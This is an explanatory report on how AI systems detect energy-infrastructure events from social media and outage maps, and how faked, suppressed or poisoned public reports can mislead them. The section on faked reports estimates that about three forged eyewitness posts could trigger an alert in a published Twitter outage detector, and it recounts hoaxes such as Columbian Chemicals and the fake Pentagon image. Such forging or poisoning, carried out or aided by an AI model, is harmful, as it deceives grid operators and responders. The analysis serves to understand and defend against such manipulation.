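# Manipulation of public information used by AI to detect events in energy infrastructure

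## Public information in the monitoring of energy systems

Companies that run power grids, pipelines and refineries monitor them mainly through telemetry, the measurements sent by their own equipment, such as meter readings, substation voltages and pipeline pressures. They and their governments now also use public information, meaning anything software can collect without privileged access, such as social media posts, news, utilities' outage maps and the positions ships broadcast. Some of this software uses AI to read the information and raise an alert when it points to a blackout, an accident or an attack. This is called event detection, which means automatically inferring from a stream of data that something has happened, and where and when.

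Telemetry comes from devices that the operator owns, but anyone can publish public information, including people who want to deceive the operator. Deception matters most for critical energy infrastructure, the power, gas and oil facilities whose failure would seriously harm a society. Operators accept the risk because their own instruments miss a good deal.

### What telemetry leaves out

Operators need situational awareness, a current picture of what is happening on and around the system, but telemetry covers some parts of the system better than others. Utilities have traditionally taken measurements at only a few points in low-voltage grids, the local networks that supply homes and shops. *Enhancing Observability in Distribution Grids using Smart Meter Data* (2016) attributes this to limited instrumentation, low past investment and the large scale of residential networks.

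When a local line fails, the utility traditionally learns of it from customers who report it, or from smart meters that send a "last gasp" message as they lose power. *Distribution Grid Line Outage Identification with Unknown Pattern and Performance Guarantee* (2023) points out that a house with solar panels or a battery can still have power after the circuit feeding it fails, so its meter sends no message. Many houses have no smart meter. *Consensus based phase connectivity identification for distribution network with limited observability* (2023) reports that fewer than 5% of residential customers in Germany had one at the time. Holders of meter data there also had no general legal duty to share it with the local network operator, which had to request past readings and received them too late to use in running the grid.

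Operators also see little of one another's systems. The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada began when power lines sagged into trees, and it left more than 50 million people without electricity. *A dataset of recorded electricity outages by United States county 2014–2022* (Brelsford, Tennille and colleagues, 2024) reports that investigators named inadequate situational awareness as the second of the blackout's four major causes. It adds that a view of neighbouring utilities might have prevented or lessened the cascading failure. Estimating how many people had lost power took several hours.

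Monitoring can also miss events around a site and effects further down the supply chain. A transformer's sensors do not register a wildfire on the next ridge or a shooting near the gate until it damages something. After the cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline company in May 2021, the US government understood how the shutdown affected crude flows and refineries, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a research centre of the Department of Energy, says the government could not tell how shortages would affect filling stations in particular regions.

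Public information suits some of these gaps better than others. People post about dark streets, smoke and queues for petrol, and utilities publish counts of customers without power that neighbouring utilities can read. Public information can't help detect faster electrical disturbances. The blackout that hit continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 unfolded in about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Small solar generation was one of the blind spots. pv magazine reports that local network operators lacked actual production data for generators below 1 MW, which social media posts could not have supplied. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, recommends better monitoring and closer data exchange among the electricity companies themselves.

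### Two systems at the US Department of Energy

The Department of Energy uses public information in two different ways. One relies on Dataminr, a company that sells alerts about breaking events. Its product for public bodies, First Alert, applies AI to more than a million public sources, according to Dataminr's *First Alert in Action* (2024). In January 2025 the department began using Dataminr's language-processing AI for information on incidents around its sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The department disclosed this use in its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025, which White House rules require.

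FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* quotes the inventory entry, which says the department uses the AI "in place of a large team" that it would otherwise need for "coding and development of emergency services facilitation". The wording is awkward, but Stephen Weymouth, a Georgetown University professor whom FedScoop consulted, took it to mean that the department had bought a system instead of paying federal employees to build and staff one. That does not mean the AI replaced the people who respond to emergencies, and NNSA's *Emergency Management* describes an operations centre with staff on duty around the clock. It is less clear how those staff check an alert, because the department gave no information in the inventory about how it mitigates the tool's risks and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

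The inventory also does not give a full count of such tools. The department reported 340 uses of AI for 2025, but GovExec (2026) notes that agencies need not report national security uses, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are entirely exempt. The Pentagon is a much larger customer of the same company. In August 2026 it awarded Dataminr a $318 million contract that runs to June 2031 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology*). Because several agencies rely on one supplier, a false report that gets past its filters could reach them at the same time, and each might take the others' concern as a sign that the report is true.

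Customers pay for speed. In Dataminr's *Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence*, a military watch centre credits the service with reporting a plane crash over the Potomac at least 20 to 30 minutes before local news. The vendor chose this testimonial, so it doesn't indicate typical performance. An alert this early is also hard to check, because few other accounts of the event exist yet.

The department's other system, EAGLE-I (Environment for Analysis of Geo-Located Energy Information), grew out of the 2003 blackout. Every 15 minutes it checks the public outage maps of several hundred utilities, records the number of customers without power, and converts the figures into counts for each county. Brelsford and colleagues report that in 2022 it covered 456 utilities and utility groups with 146 million customers, or 92% of the total. Most of the remaining customers were served by small rural or municipal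 utilities that publish no outage data in a form the system can read. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, the National Security Council, and state and local responders use the figures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026), which runs the system, has released the data for 2025.

EAGLE-I collects data automatically, but nothing in the process requires a trained AI model. Brelsford and colleagues describe dozens of parsers, scripts that extract numbers from web pages in a known format, and a team that repairs them when a page changes. The process still depends on public information, which passes through several steps before it becomes a county figure. A utility's outage map normally draws on its outage management system, the software it uses to send out repair crews. According to *Quick Line Outage Identification in Urban Distribution Grids via Smart Meters* (2021), that system traditionally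 relies on customer reports. A federal outage count may therefore have started as a customer's phone call. Because such reports pass through the utility before they reach the map, the count is probably much harder to fake than a post on social media.

PowerOutage.us, a service separate from EAGLE-I, polls utilities' outage data every 10 to 20 minutes, according to *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state*. If the two services show the same number for a county, they may have copied it from the same utility. In that case their agreement does not corroborate the number, because corroboration requires a source that does not depend on the first one.

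### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events, and recall is the share of real events that produce an alert. Suppose a region has 20 real outages in a month, and a detector raises 25 alerts, 15 of which each match a different real outage. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Staff spend time on the ten false alerts, and the operator has to find out about the five missed outages some other way. Making the detector more sensitive will usually catch more of the missed outages but also produce more false alerts.

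Neither number depends on which events the detector misses. Missing one more outage lowers recall only from 75% to 70%, even if that outage was at a hospital. An adversary may care about a single event, so good monthly averages provide limited reassurance.

### Faking, suppression and poisoning

An adversary can fake public information by publishing reports of an event that did not happen. If five fake reports in the example each trigger an alert, the detector raises 30 alerts, of which 15 are correct, so precision drops to 50% and recall does not change. An adversary can also suppress reports of a real event by removing them, blocking them or drowning them out. If suppression hides three of the outages that the detector would have caught, recall falls to 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision also falls, to 12 out of 22, because the 10 original false alerts remain.

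Poisoning means planting false material in the data a model learns from or looks up. It can take place long before the event it is meant to affect, and it can lead a detector to report outages that are not there or to miss real ones. Current products are vulnerable to it, at least in principle. Harper reports that Dataminr trains its language models on records of past events and that its newest version searches public information for "corroborating data" as an event unfolds. This is not evidence that anyone has poisoned the tool.

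All three differ from breaking into a control system. An intruder there can cause an outage without deceiving anyone, by opening a circuit breaker or stopping a pump. Falsifying sensor readings is more similar to them because it also works by deceiving the operator, but the attacker must gain access to the device or the link that carries its data. Manipulating public information may require only a social network account. The categories can overlap. Someone who broke into a utility's website and altered its outage map would have committed an intrusion, but EAGLE-I would receive a faked public report.

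False messages can also affect the grid by changing customers' behavior, with no detector involved. *Weaponizing Disinformation Against Critical Infrastructures* (Alvisi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Raman and colleagues showed 5,124 people a message offering half-price electricity between 8 and 10 p.m. and asked whether they would shift their consumption and pass the message on. The estimated share who would follow through ranged from 3.2% to 26.8%, depending on how the message spread. In a simulated city where 15% of people owned electric cars and 30% received the message at the start, the resulting surge in demand cut power to between 5.6% and 100% of residents. This very wide range is based on what people said in a survey they would do. In that scenario the false message causes a real outage, so a detector that reported the outage would be correct.

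Honest error is the hardest thing to tell apart from manipulation because both can produce identical false data. Alvisi and colleagues follow the usual distinction between disinformation, which its makers spread for gain or to deceive, and misinformation, which is false but not intended to harm. EAGLE-I has many ordinary faults. Utilities swap latitude and longitude, leave resolved outages on display, or launch a new map while the old address still provides outdated numbers. EAGLE-I staff check weekly for utilities whose count has not changed for more than four days, so a frozen count can go unnoticed for days. Maps also tend to time out in extreme weather, when many people are viewing them, and the public archive does not distinguish counties with no outages from counties with no data. Brelsford and colleagues logged about 1.1 million collection errors in more than 70 million visits, or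 at most about 1.6%.

To detect manipulation, an operator has to distinguish it from these errors. The errors mostly affect one source at a time, and they mostly occur regardless of how much harm they would do, though the bad-weather timeouts open gaps just when the data matters most. An adversary, by contrast, can choose the time and place and make several sources agree.

### Who might try it, and why

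Alvisi and colleagues worry most clearly about states, which have the money, expertise and organisation for a long campaign and already direct cyber operations at critical infrastructure. They treat disinformation of this kind as a hybrid threat, a hostile act that combines several means and is hard to detect. They also examine the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software, which came to light in March 2024. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. Suspicion fell on a state, though without proof. The case involved computer code rather than outage reports, but it shows that a long clean record does not prove a source's good faith.

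Alvisi and colleagues discuss attackers' motives most fully for a simulated attack on Chicago's road traffic, and those motives apply fairly well to energy too. An attacker might want to spread fear, damage a local economy or embarrass a politician. A false alarm could also draw police and emergency crews away from the real target. Other motives are more specific to energy. A trader could profit if people believed a false report of a refinery fire for a few minutes. A saboteur would gain from suppressing reports of a real fire, and so might a government or company that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure. People who suppress reports might never publish anything false, so the usual definitions of disinformation, which were written to cover lies, fit suppression badly.

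It is uncertain how likely any of this is. Alvisi and colleagues found little research on disinformation against infrastructure outside elections and government, and their own electric grid case is hypothetical.

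## How a detector turns public reports into an alert

A false or missing report matters only if it changes what the detector reports to the operator, so the effect of manipulation depends on how the detector works. Vendors usually keep those details private, but *Virtual Power Outage Detection Using Social Sensors* (Bauman, Tuzhilin and Zaczynski, 2015) describes a system that finds power cuts from posts on Twitter, now X, in enough detail to trace a post to an alert. A company that collects social media posts for electric utilities deployed the system as part of a larger product, and one of the paper's authors led the deployment.

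The system gathers posts that contain certain phrases, keeps the ones that read like eyewitness reports, and raises an alert when several arrive close together from one utility's territory. Newer detectors use large language models (AI programs trained on huge amounts of text) for much of this work, but go through similar stages. Each stage relies on posters being honest in a particular way.

### Collecting posts and picking out eyewitnesses

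An expert chose three phrases: "power outage", "no power" and "electric failure". Software then replaced the words with synonyms in every combination, producing 110 phrases. Some were useful, such as "electrical blackout", and others made little sense. Bauman and colleagues kept them all because they wanted to catch as many reports as possible, and a later stage could discard irrelevant posts. From 18 August 2014 to 25 January 2015, the system collected 117,490 posts containing at least one of the phrases.

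A phrase list works as long as people describe an outage in the words its makers expected. It misses a report that says only that the whole street has gone dark, and it also matches invented reports that use a common phrase.

Most posts with outage-related phrases do not report a current outage. They announce maintenance, warn of a coming storm or recall a past blackout. In *#Outage*, Paul, Ermakov and colleagues (2020) examined 18,097 posts from seven hurricanes that hit the United States between 2012 and 2018. All contained outage-related keywords, but 13,957 (77%) reported no actual outage. Even people found the posts hard to sort. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made so many errors and contradicted one another so often that Paul and colleagues discarded their labels and had 80 computer science students, working in pairs, label the posts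 again.

To filter their own collection, Bauman and colleagues hand-labelled 4,000 posts to train and test a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It was trained to identify posts by people who had witnessed an outage and written about it immediately. It used features such as a post's words, length, links, capital letters, emotional tone and past-tense verbs, as well as words such as "news" or "police" in the user name. Length was among the strongest clues. Witnesses write short posts and rarely add links or repost someone else.

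The classifier marked 34,436 posts, or 29% of the collection, as eyewitness reports. Its F1 score for such reports was 0.74 on the test posts. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. A version trained on 40 labelled posts, which an algorithm had picked as the most instructive, scored 0.71, so adapting the method to gas or water failures might take little labelling.

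None of these clues shows whether the power is out. The classifier learned how honest eyewitnesses write, so it would give the same score to a fabricated report written the same way.

### Finding a burst

The classifier often errs, so the system doesn't rely on a single post. It looks for a burst, which is a group of eyewitness posts that arrive unusually close together from the same place. Bauman and colleagues divided the United States into 281 regions, each served by one power company. The system assigns a post to a region by the post's GPS coordinates or, if it has none, by the home location in the author's profile.

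The detector finds bursts of messages using the method in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002). Messages arrive unevenly even when nothing special is happening, so a program that reacts to every short gap between them will find many spurious bursts. Such a program will also split a long burst whenever people pause.

Kleinberg's solution models the stream as switching between hidden states, such as quiet and busy. Within a state, the gap *x* between consecutive messages has the probability density f(x) = αe^(−αx), where α is the average number of messages per unit of time. The busy state has a larger α, so short gaps are more likely in it. The algorithm finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty for the whole stream. Each gap adds −ln f(x), which is lower when the gap is more likely in that state. Each switch between states adds a further penalty,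 so the algorithm does not switch because of one odd gap, a resistance Kleinberg calls "inertia".

His full version, which Bauman and colleagues used, has a series of states, each busier than the last. It applies a penalty when the stream moves to a busier state but none when it drops back to a quieter one.

In an invented example with only two states, posts arrive every 12 hours on average in the quiet state and every 30 minutes in the busy state, and moving up to the busy state carries a penalty of 5. Two posts arrive ten minutes apart. Treating that gap as busy improves the fit by about 2.9, which is less than the penalty. A third post ten minutes later brings the improvement to about 5.7, and the algorithm declares a burst. If people then stop posting for three hours and start again at the same pace, staying in the busy state through the pause worsens the fit by about 2.6. That is less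 than the penalty of 5 for entering the busy state again, so the algorithm counts both flurries as one burst.

Bauman and colleagues run the algorithm again each time a new eyewitness post arrives. They require a burst to contain more than two posts, and chose this threshold by trying several values and balancing precision against recall. Three posts can therefore be enough, which could make a burst easy to forge. Over five months, the system found 3,750 bursts in 135 regions and none in the other 146.

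Counting posts makes sense if each one is a separate observation, as when three neighbours each report that their own lights have gone out. One person posting from three accounts provides at most one observation. The classifier screens out most reposts, but the published method does not test whether the posts in a burst come from different people or whether those people saw anything themselves.

Finally, the system searches each burst for words that suggest a cause or describe the weather, such as "branch" or "sleet". It found a possible cause in 201 of the 3,750 bursts and weather conditions in 387. Most alerts therefore gave staff only a region, a time and the posts to read.

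### How well the system worked

Bauman and colleagues compared the alerts with the records of one utility in a large urban area, which they do not name, from 25 October 2014 to 25 January 2015. In those 93 days the system collected 325 posts from the utility's region, classified 163 as eyewitness reports and found 16 bursts. Fifteen of the bursts matched an outage in the utility's records, a precision of 93.7%. The other came from hotel guests who reported that the lights had gone out on some floors. That outage was apparently real but too small for the utility to have noticed.

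Sixteen bursts are a small sample, and some of the matches could be coincidences. The utility recorded 298 outages, more than three a day, on its feeders, the lines that carry power to groups of customers. A burst counted as confirmed if any feeder in the region had failed at about the same time. If the outages had occurred at random times, and "about the same time" had meant within 12 hours before or after, roughly 96% of randomly chosen moments would have matched one. Real outages cluster in storms, so the true figure would be lower, but a match is still weaker evidence in a region with this many outages than in one with few.

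Of the 298 feeder outages, 109 coincided with a burst, which gives a recall of 36.5%. Fifteen bursts could match so many outages because several feeders often fail together. The collected data contained no posts about 151 of the outages, and another 38 drew only one or two posts each, which was below the threshold. Recall rises to 74.1% when counting only the 147 outages that people discussed on Twitter. That higher figure describes the burst detection fairly, but a control room that relied on Twitter alone would have missed nearly two-thirds of the outages.

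People may also be unable to post. Paul and colleagues found 75,349 posts with outage keywords for Hurricane Sandy in 2012 but only 26,509 for Hurricane Maria in 2017, which knocked out more than 88% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites. They suspect that many residents there could not get online. A region with few posts may therefore have no outage, or it may have one that also keeps people from posting.

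Bauman and colleagues had no utility records for a national test, so they used posts from accounts with words such as "news", "police", "power" or "alert" in their names. They assumed that every outage those accounts reported had happened, although anyone can choose such a name. They then examined 300 of the 3,750 bursts by hand. For 152 of them, one of these accounts had reported an outage within a day of the burst. For another 144, no such account had, but the person checking found the burst's own descriptions of an outage convincing. They counted the other four as false.

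These counts give a precision of 50.7% if only the accounts' reports count as confirmation, and 98.7% if the manual judgments count too. The paper's results table gives slightly different figures, 54.7% and 97.6%, which do not match its counts. Either way, the gap between the two measures is large, because nearly half of the confirmed bursts were confirmed only by someone reading the same posts that triggered the alert. That reading shows that the posts were about an outage, but not that the outage happened, so a burst of well-written false posts would have passed.

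The recall estimate used a sample of 300 cases in which a supposedly reliable account had reported an outage in a region on a given day. The system found 169 of them, or 56.3%. It missed 73 that individuals had posted about, with an average of 1.82 posts each, and 58 that no individual had posted about. Excluding those 58 raises recall to 69.8%. Neither the national test nor the one at the utility involved anyone trying to deceive the system.

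### Finding the place

Repair crews need a more precise location than a utility's whole territory. GPS coordinates would provide one, but only about 1% of tweets carried them. In *Mapping near-real-time power outages from social media* (2019), Mao and colleagues at Oak Ridge used the place names that people write in their posts. They trained a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions, so it can use the words on either side of "Jackson" to distinguish the city from a person. This let them locate about 20 times as many posts as GPS alone.

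One classifier for identifying posts about real outages was right 86% of the time. Its usefulness also depends on what share of the posts it processes report real outages. In the hurricane collection, that share was 23%. If a classifier were 86% accurate on both real and irrelevant posts, about 65% of the posts it accepted from such a collection would be genuine.

A post about a disaster may name places that were not damaged. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post about an earthquake in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. The post names five places, including the Mangla Dam, but the damage was to a canal that starts at the dam and to the Mirpur area. Software that flagged every name would report trouble at a major hydroelectric dam. Hameed and colleagues trained language models to separate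 damaged places from others, and the models reached an F1 score of 0.74 for the places and 0.69 for the kind of damage.

Hameed and colleagues also note that a profile's home location may not be where the author is when posting. A detector can avoid that problem by taking the location from the text, but it then relies on what the author writes, and anyone, anywhere, can report an outage in a town they have never seen.

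### Extracting events with language models

Early language models needed training for this work. *Transfer Learning for Power Outage Detection Task with Limited Training Data* (Owolabi, 2023) tested one called BERT on 4,000 posts, half of them about outages. Without labelled examples, BERT was right 54% of the time, which was little better than chance and worse than older methods. Its accuracy rose to 81.3% with 100 examples and 91.2% with 1,000. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that newer models often need only written instructions, perhaps with a few examples.

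The newer models also extract events from posts, turning free text into records with fixed fields. Li and colleagues divide the task into parts. A model finds the word that signals an event, such as "exploded", and assigns the event a type. It then looks for who or what was involved, when and where. From a post about a transformer that blew up at six o'clock and darkened a street, the model would record the type of event as an equipment failure, along with the time, the street and the effect. Software can compare such records far more easily than sentences, and nobody has to predict every phrase a customer might use.

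Longer documents are harder to interpret. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) applied ten language models to publications collected by the United Nations disaster agency and tested the results on 217 human-annotated documents. Such reports mix real disasters with recommendations, hypothetical scenarios and accounts of several past events. Software may correctly identify a town but link it to the wrong disaster. A safety report that discusses an imagined pipeline explosion next to a real one poses the same difficulty.

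Models can also hallucinate details that the text does not contain. Li and colleagues argue that fixed fields help, because people or software can check each entry against the original. That check catches the model's errors but not false posts, because a record can match a post in every field and still describe an event that never happened.

### Grouping reports of the same event

One explosion can produce hundreds of posts, but an operator wants one alert, so systems group reports that seem to describe the same event. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported misbehaviour by AI systems, did this with 895 posts because a single incident drew the original report, comments, press coverage and follow-ups. A language model helped to summarise each post. Software then scored how much the wording of each pair of summaries overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and grouped posts whose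 average similarity was at least 0.45.

Word overlap misses reports that describe the same event in different words. *Can LLMs Forecast Internet Traffic from Social Media?* (2025) instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It treats two events as duplicates if their embeddings are very close and their dates are the same. The date check is needed because reports of two outages in the same suburb a month apart can read almost identically. *SoMe* (2025), a set of test tasks for AI agents, groups posts by location as well as time and uses software to summarize each group with a title, place and time. People then checked every summary against the posts and removed the invalid ones, a step that a real-time detector would usually have to skip.

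A similarity threshold that is too loose merges separate outages in neighbouring towns, and one that is too strict splits a single outage into several. Whatever the threshold, the size of a group does not show how many people saw the event, because two strangers on the same street may write nearly the same sentence and one person can write ten versions that share hardly a word. A large group is therefore strong evidence only if its posts come from people writing independently, as with the older method of counting posts.

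### Looking up background

A post rarely includes the context needed to interpret it. For example, a report of smoke near a substation is easier to interpret if the reader knows how many customers the substation serves and whether the utility has planned work there. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies such context. The software converts a collection of documents into embeddings and stores them. It converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the language model to use in its answer. The model can then use facts that were not in its training data, including some from the past hour.

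*A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) also has a model write the questions. It groups text by topic, generates questions about each group, answers them by retrieval and combines the answers into summaries. Schwarz (2025), in *Towards an Open Source Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Platform for Automation*, combined grouping, retrieval and a network of linked facts, and tried the system on Hurricane Harvey and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Its reports scored up to 89% on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the facts in two texts agree.

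Commercial products use the same idea on a much larger scale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that AI agents built by Dataminr, the Department of Energy's supplier, generate and answer hundreds of questions about each event as it develops. They search the company's usual public sources, an archive of over 15 years, and the wider internet. Dataminr has announced that it will extend these agents to its First Alert service.

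Retrieval can go wrong without any adversary. Ziaullah, Ofli and Imran (2024), in *Monitoring Critical Infrastructure Facilities During Disasters Using Large Language Models*, tried to track the condition of 140 hospitals, fire stations, bridges and other facilities in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Broward County, Florida. They found no suitable public data, so they had a language model write 1,933 posts about damage and mixed them with real ones, where they made up about 2% of the total. When they searched for posts about a particular facility, only slightly more than 3% of the results concerned it. Many of the others described damage to a different facility. A second model then used these results to judge whether the facility was open, and its F1 score was only about 0.2 in both places. Both models date from 2023, and current ones interpret text far better, but a search for similar text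 will still tend to return posts about similar facilities nearby.

The correct answer in this test was the status in the latest post that gave one. That rule is reasonable when people report what they see, because conditions change and newer reports are usually better. A detector that followed it would let whoever last posted a status determine whether it reported a facility as open or closed.

Background documents are also reliable only if their authors are honest, and an adversary could plant false documents in advance. Even an honestly reported article from a local news site doesn't corroborate an alert if the site based it on the same posts that triggered the alert.

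### Writing the alert

In the last stage, the detector summarizes this material for busy readers. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses BERT models to sort posts by type, place, topic and emotional tone, and a generative model to write a different report for each group of responders. Dataminr offers briefs that update automatically as an event unfolds, and advertises them as 99.5% accurate.

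A summary saves time but omits some of the details a reader would use to judge the evidence. In Bauman's system, an operator could open the three posts behind an alert and notice that they came from new accounts. A summary that mentions "reports of an outage" may not show whether it is based on three posts or three hundred.

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) finds that many automated reporting systems sort posts into categories, such as infrastructure damage, and then implicitly treat all posts in a category as equal. An official's confirmed observation and an anonymous exaggeration can enter the summary with the same weight.

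The system built by Douglas and colleagues also has a language model rate each post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and give a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100. For comparison, the model receives the US Geological Survey's estimates of how strongly the ground shook at the post's location and how much harm to expect. Because a model's ratings can vary between attempts, the system collects several and combines them. Douglas and colleagues applied this to more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes and produced separate reports for different combinations of plausibility and confidence, so that unlikely claims could be sent to someone for checking instead of being discarded.

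A report can be plausible without being true. After a strong earthquake, an invented report of a blackout in a badly shaken town fits the estimates well, while a true report of a failed substation in a town that barely shook fits them poorly.

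## Faked reports of events that did not happen

An adversary can cause a false alert only if invented reports pass the same checks as honest ones. In the Twitter system that Bauman and colleagues built, the posts must use one of 110 phrases, read like eyewitness accounts, come from one utility's territory and arrive close together. The first three conditions are easy to meet because the phrases are everyday English, the classifier responds to style, and an account's owner can type in any home location. The last condition takes several posts, so the effort needed to fake an event depends mostly on how many posts the detector requires.

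### The price of a forged burst

The system requires three eyewitness reports within an hour to detect a burst. In the test at a single utility, it classified 163 posts as eyewitness reports over 93 days, or about 1.75 a day. If posts arrived at random at that rate, three would fall within the same hour only about once in seven months. The 16 bursts contained at least 48 of the 163 posts, so the rate outside them was at most 1.24 a day. With so few posts at normal times, three forged ones within an hour would look very much like a real burst.

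This is inferred from the published settings, and Bauman and colleagues did not try to fool their own system. The classifier would probably reject some forged posts, as it rejects some honest ones, and the penalties in the burst algorithm affect how close together the rest would have to be. An attacker might actually need five or six posts, but fifty seems implausible.

An operator could raise the threshold to exclude fakes, but the system would then also miss small real outages. In the national test, the outages that individuals had posted about but the system missed drew an average of 1.82 posts each. A higher threshold would also exclude outages that now just qualify with three or four. The utility's 16 bursts shared at most 163 posts and each had at least three, so no more than six of them can have had 20 posts or more. Raising the threshold from three posts to 20 would have required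 a forger to write only 17 more posts, but it would have discarded at least ten of the 16 alerts, at least nine of which matched an outage in the utility's records.

### The Columbian Chemicals hoax

On 11 September 2014, a group of forgers spread reports of an explosion that never happened at a chemical plant in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The parish has many plants that process chemicals and natural gas. At about 8:30 a.m., residents began to receive text messages warning of toxic fumes. The messages gave a slightly garbled version of the name of a real plant, Columbian Chemicals, which made carbon black, a petroleum product. A stream of Twitter posts described a huge explosion there. Adrian Chen wrote a detailed account of the hoax for The New York Times Magazine in 2015, which StopFake has republished.

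The forgers posted a picture of flames, a video of thick smoke, and what looked like security footage from a local petrol station. A doctored screenshot showed the story on CNN's home page, and another video showed a television that seemed to carry an Islamic State claim of responsibility. The forgers also built working copies of the websites of Louisiana newspapers and television stations. A Wikipedia page about the disaster cited one of the fake videos. Software that searched for a second source could have found a news site, an encyclopedia entry and a video, all from the same operation.

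The hoax fooled local people only briefly. Three residents phoned Duval Arthur, who ran the parish's emergency preparedness office. He had heard nothing from the plant and mainly worried that one of his staff had sent an alert without telling him. He called his staff and then the company, which reported no problems. About two hours after the first text message, the company published a denial. *Statement on Hoax Regarding Toxic Gas Release* (2014), from the plant's owner, Birla Carbon, denies any gas release, explosion or other incident. It mentions the text message but not the Twitter posts, which went on for hours.

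Recorded Future's *#ColumbianChemicals Hoax* says the company's automated threat-monitoring system captured nearly 5,000 reports from nearly 1,000 authors on 11 and 12 September, and that at a glance they seemed to describe a real disaster. Chen writes of dozens of fake accounts and hundreds of tweets, so the larger count may include real people who joined in. The company does not say whether its system sent anyone an alert, but the volume of reports alone would have passed any threshold low enough to detect ordinary outages.

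Recorded Future then looked for signs that could have exposed the hoax. The forgers had addressed their posts to 267 Twitter profiles, most often those of national figures. A business correspondent at Fox News and the former presidential candidate Ron Paul received 46 posts each, while the local sheriff's office received none. Someone who had just seen a plant explode would be more likely to call for help nearby. Recorded Future also compared the followers of 876 accounts over time and found that 603 had gained none, which suggests that few outsiders responded.

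Recorded Future argues that forgers can't easily correct their choice of audience, because a local official who receives a post may check it. The argument is plausible, but the company developed it from one case that it already knew was a hoax. It also took its example of normal behaviour from the disclosure of a software flaw, which people may discuss quite differently from an industrial accident.

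Chen linked the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St. Petersburg that paid hundreds of Russians to post pro-Kremlin material under false names. He told PBS News Hour that it was unclear how the hoaxes related to this routine work.

### A photograph of the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake image that appeared to show a large plume of smoke near the Pentagon caused alarm. Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) traces the image from its first appearance on Facebook to Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. It was also posted by an account called Bloomberg Feed, which had paid for Twitter's verification badge and had no connection with Bloomberg News.

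Some investors apparently believed the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon for a few minutes, and the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.3%. According to Fox Business' *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter, sparking further AI concerns*, the Dow Jones index fell 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. and recovered at about 10:13 as news of the hoax spread.

Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed out that the fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted pictures or claimed to have seen the explosion. A local fire captain said that no building in Arlington looked like the one shown, according to Washington Post reporting reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Kertscher, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, dates the fire department's formal denial, a tweet, to just before 10:30, about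 a quarter of an hour after the market had recovered.

Searching for other witnesses worked well in this case because the forger had supplied only one picture, but it would have worked badly in Louisiana, where the forgers also invented witnesses.

It is uncertain whether software helped cause the fall. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) asserts that AI systems tracking social media picked up the image and began betting against shares. In DW's *AI: Are stock markets ready for it?* (2023), Adam Kobeissi, who edits a market newsletter, blamed programs that trade on headlines within milliseconds. Nir Vulkan, a professor of business economics at Oxford, doubted that they were the main cause, because most of the money that algorithms manage is in slower funds that would ignore such a short dip. Vulkan's point makes a large automated sell-off less likely, but some fast programs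 could still have reacted, though neither man identified one that did.

An earlier scare of the same kind occurred in April 2013, when the Associated Press's Twitter account carried a false report of a bombing at the White House. The news agency said it had been hacked. Fortune (2013) reported that the market dropped 140 points within minutes and recovered just as fast. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were already selling news in a form that trading programs could read. A forger who controls an account with that much authority may not need a burst of posts, because many readers and some programs will act on one.

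### Energy sites in the war with Iran

In the clearest recent energy case, President Trump posted video of explosions engulfing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, and wrote that the island was "being blown to smithereens". He posted it on 30 August 2026, hours after the United States and Iran had exchanged fire for the first time since July. Stewart and Lawder reported for Reuters that it was unclear whether the post was a threat or an attack was taking place. Several hours later there was still no evidence of an attack, and the White House and the Defense Department had not answered questions.

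In 2026, Trump posted a video of a strike that had not happened. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that AI had generated the footage and that Iran called the post "laughable". In PBS News' *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up' by posting AI video* (2026), the vice president attributed the post to Trump's style on social media, and the broadcaster described the scene as stylised and imaginary. Trump may have intended a threat, in which case this was not faking in the usual sense. Software that reads posts to detect events would have faced much the same problem either way. The strike was plausible because Trump commanded the forces that would have carried it out and had repeatedly threatened the target, and because real fighting had just resumed.

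It is unclear who, if anyone, believed the faked report, or whether any automated system raised an alert. The doubt lasted for hours, compared with minutes for the Pentagon picture, partly because the officials best placed to end it stayed silent. Edwards (2026), in *Trump threatens to blow Kharg Island ‘to smithereens’*, reported a rise in oil prices, but this does not settle either question because the real strikes are enough to explain it.

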